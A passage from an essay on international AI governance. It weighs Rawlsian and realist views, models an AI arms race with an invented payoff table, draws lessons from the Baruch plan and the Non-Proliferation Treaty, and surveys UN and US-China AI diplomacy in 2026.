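Tan could accept this, since a state can deal with a government without recognising it as an equal in good standing. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear testing and missiles with the Soviet Union while condemning its labour camps. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western states accepted Europe's borders and the Soviet bloc accepted human rights commitments. Dissidents in Moscow founded a group to report violations of these commitments. The authorities jailed many of its members and the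 group disbanded in 1982, but the commitments remained in place.

The dispute over toleration matters less for restrictions and inspections, which need every capable state to take part, than for sharing benefits and allocating votes. Other states would be complicit if they gave a persecuting government face-recognition systems, but not if they told it about a dangerous accident. The difficulty arises when such a government refuses to sign the safety terms unless it gets the technology.

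### The realist objection

Realist scholars of international politics think the main problem is that even two admirable governments would have reason to distrust each other, which settling who deserves membership would not solve. Kenneth Waltz gives the classic version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher power can protect states, so each must protect itself. Even a state that wants only to be safe has to consider what another could do to it, because the other's intentions may change with its next leader.

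Waltz adds that fear can keep states from cooperating even when both would gain. If one state gains twice as much, it may later use the difference to harm the other. An insecure state therefore asks who will gain more, whereas Rawls's peoples do not care about relative power.

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* first appeared in 1948, made the objection a moral one. He argued that a person may decide to act justly whatever the consequences for himself, but a head of government has no right to risk the survival of the people in his care. He also thought that states have arms because they expect to fight, so they will not disarm until they have settled the conflicts between them. He believed that lasting peace required a world state, but he saw no prospect of one.

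AI makes these fears worse. A state that trains a model in secret might gain a lead that keeps growing. The chips that run a hospital's software can also serve an army, so a large civilian industry can hide a military one. A thief can copy a model without removing anything, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. And a government that discovers it has been cheated has no one it can ask to restore its position.

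In this example, two states each decide whether to race to build a very powerful system or hold back. The figures in the table are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| If the system is a prize: hold back | 6 | 0 |
| If the system is a prize: race | 9 | 3 |
| If the system endangers its builder too: hold back | 6 | 0 |
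| If the system endangers its builder too: race | 4 | 1 |

When the system is a prize, each state does better by racing, getting 9 rather than 6 if the other holds back and 3 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 3, although both could have had 6, and expressing goodwill in a treaty's preamble does not change these payoffs.

### Inspectors and shared danger

Inspectors can change these payoffs. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret project before it finishes, and a state that races while the other holds back gets 9 if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught. Racing is then worth 5.5 on average. Holding back is worth 6, so each state does better to comply as long as it expects the other to.

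Inspectors do not have to catch everyone, but they have to be quick, because evidence that arrives after a state has trained and copied its model is of little use. Large chip clusters make inspection easier because they take months to build and use a great deal of electricity. Better training methods make it harder because they let a state cheat with fewer chips.

The figures also show why Rawls thought a modus vivendi fragile. Suppose one state develops its industry until winning the race would be worth 15 to it. With the same inspectors, racing is now worth 8.5 on average, so the state cheats. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to catch about 70 per cent of secret projects. A government that would give up as much as 3 to honour terms it thought fair would still comply, because subtracting 3 from 8.5 leaves 5.5, less than it gains by complying. Rawls would not describe a sense of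 justice as a number to subtract, but the example shows how it could keep a state compliant when inspections and self-interest are no longer enough, without having to replace either.

A different reply to the realist is that the system may be a danger rather than a prize. In the lower half of the table, a state that wins the race gets only 4, because its own system may escape its control. Holding back is then best if the other state also holds back, but racing is still slightly better if the other races. Each state therefore needs some confidence in the other, and with these figures holding back is the better choice when the chance that the other will do so is above one in three.

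How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on what it expects from winning the race. If it thought winning would be worth 5.5 rather than 4, it would need to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival would also hold back. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". A leader who believes this needs more trust in a rival than one who expects disaster. The reply from shared danger works only if both governments accept the forecast and each knows that the other does.

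A realist can accept all this, since Waltz never denied that states cooperate when their interests coincide. In a 1981 essay he argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might make states more cautious, because they could easily see how destructive a war would be. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because developers may not know how dangerous a system is until they have built it. But Waltz's central point still holds, because someone must act on what inspections find, and between great powers this usually falls to the other power.

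### The plan that failed

Governments have tried to solve this problem before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and search for secret work. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of states that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

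The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own research while America still had the bomb, and American allies would have had a majority in the new authority. The Soviet plan required America to give up its atomic bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

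In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The episode shows how hard it is for a leader and a follower to agree on an order of steps. It doesn't prove that a fairer offer would have worked, since historians disagree about whether either government expected to succeed. The MIRI draft avoids the dispute over order by having the United States and China accept the same limit at the same time. It also lets each of them block the council's decisions. This veto would have met one of the Soviet Union's main objections, but it brings back the weakness that Baruch wanted to remove, since a great power that broke the rules could block its own punishment.

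### The unequal bargain that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, succeeded on much less equal terms. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty offers them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

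By the United Nations' count, 191 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is nearly every country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises bring the total to nine. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty may not be the main reason there are fewer, because many states had American or Soviet protection and did not want to pay for a bomb.

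States without nuclear weapons had good reason to accept the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because their neighbours were promising to forgo the weapons too. But fear and pressure also played a part, so the treaty's large membership is evidence that governments will sign an unequal agreement, not that the agreement is fair. Resentment of the treaty has lasted. All five recognised nuclear powers still have warheads, although the world total has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

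The treaty has also survived a large shift in power. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory, and all three sent them to Russia and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. South Africa had already dismantled the bombs it had built in secret. These cases are evidence against the view that states never give up an advantage, though Ukraine's later history supports that view. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have used the warheads to defend itself, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but governments asked to give up powerful AI will remember the case.

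An unequal bargain like the nuclear treaty would be harder to repeat with AI, for two reasons. Countries could become rich without the bomb, but without advanced AI they may fall behind in almost everything. A lead in AI might also widen by itself, which the nuclear powers' lead did not. Countries behind in AI would therefore probably ask for more benefits than the treaty gave countries without the bomb, and for a date by which their position would improve.

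A state whose participation is necessary may also join late. France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The treaty survived their absence, but the delay did harm, because China helped Pakistan develop a nuclear bomb in the early 1980s and gave it a weapon design. States could not wait that long for a country racing to develop advanced AI to join an AI agreement.

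### The United Nations track

Current diplomacy on AI is far less ambitious than either nuclear plan. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can impose limits or carry out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

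The panel could still give two countries that sincerely disagree about a risk a shared account of the evidence, which Rawls's theory does not provide. Climate negotiators have had such a panel since 1988. It has made some excuses hard to sustain, though it hasn't made the negotiators agree on who should cut emissions. The AI panel starts at a disadvantage because the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

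The United States has opposed strong global rules. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, though, Trump said that both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if by regulations he meant national rules or a deal between the United States and China.

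A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and would also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply globally (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A realist would observe that each position suits the government that holds it, because the country in the lead wants freedom of action and the country behind gains from a forum where many states support it. China's argument could still be right, since the states with the least power also do best in a body that includes them.

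### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

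On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article also reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons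 in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding or which operations count as major.

The understanding therefore settles part of one of the four decisions. It restricts what states may do but provides no way to check that they comply, and it requires little that a careful general would not want anyway. If a commander under attack came to believe that the other side had let its machines decide faster, nothing in the understanding would reassure him.

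Meanwhile, the competition over chips intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments cooperate where neither gains an advantage over the other and compete where relative strength is at stake, which is close to what Waltz would predict.

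The dialogue promised by November was late and had still not taken place on the 24th. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the 27th as the agreed date, with preparations going on through the trade talks. There is no public confirmation yet that the two sides met that day.

An incident channel can work as a modus vivendi, since both governments want to know about a runaway system whichever is stronger. Rules on releasing models would require more of them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty to test would slow the leading companies down, and each government would have to decide whether to enforce it on its own companies when the other country's companies might be cheating.
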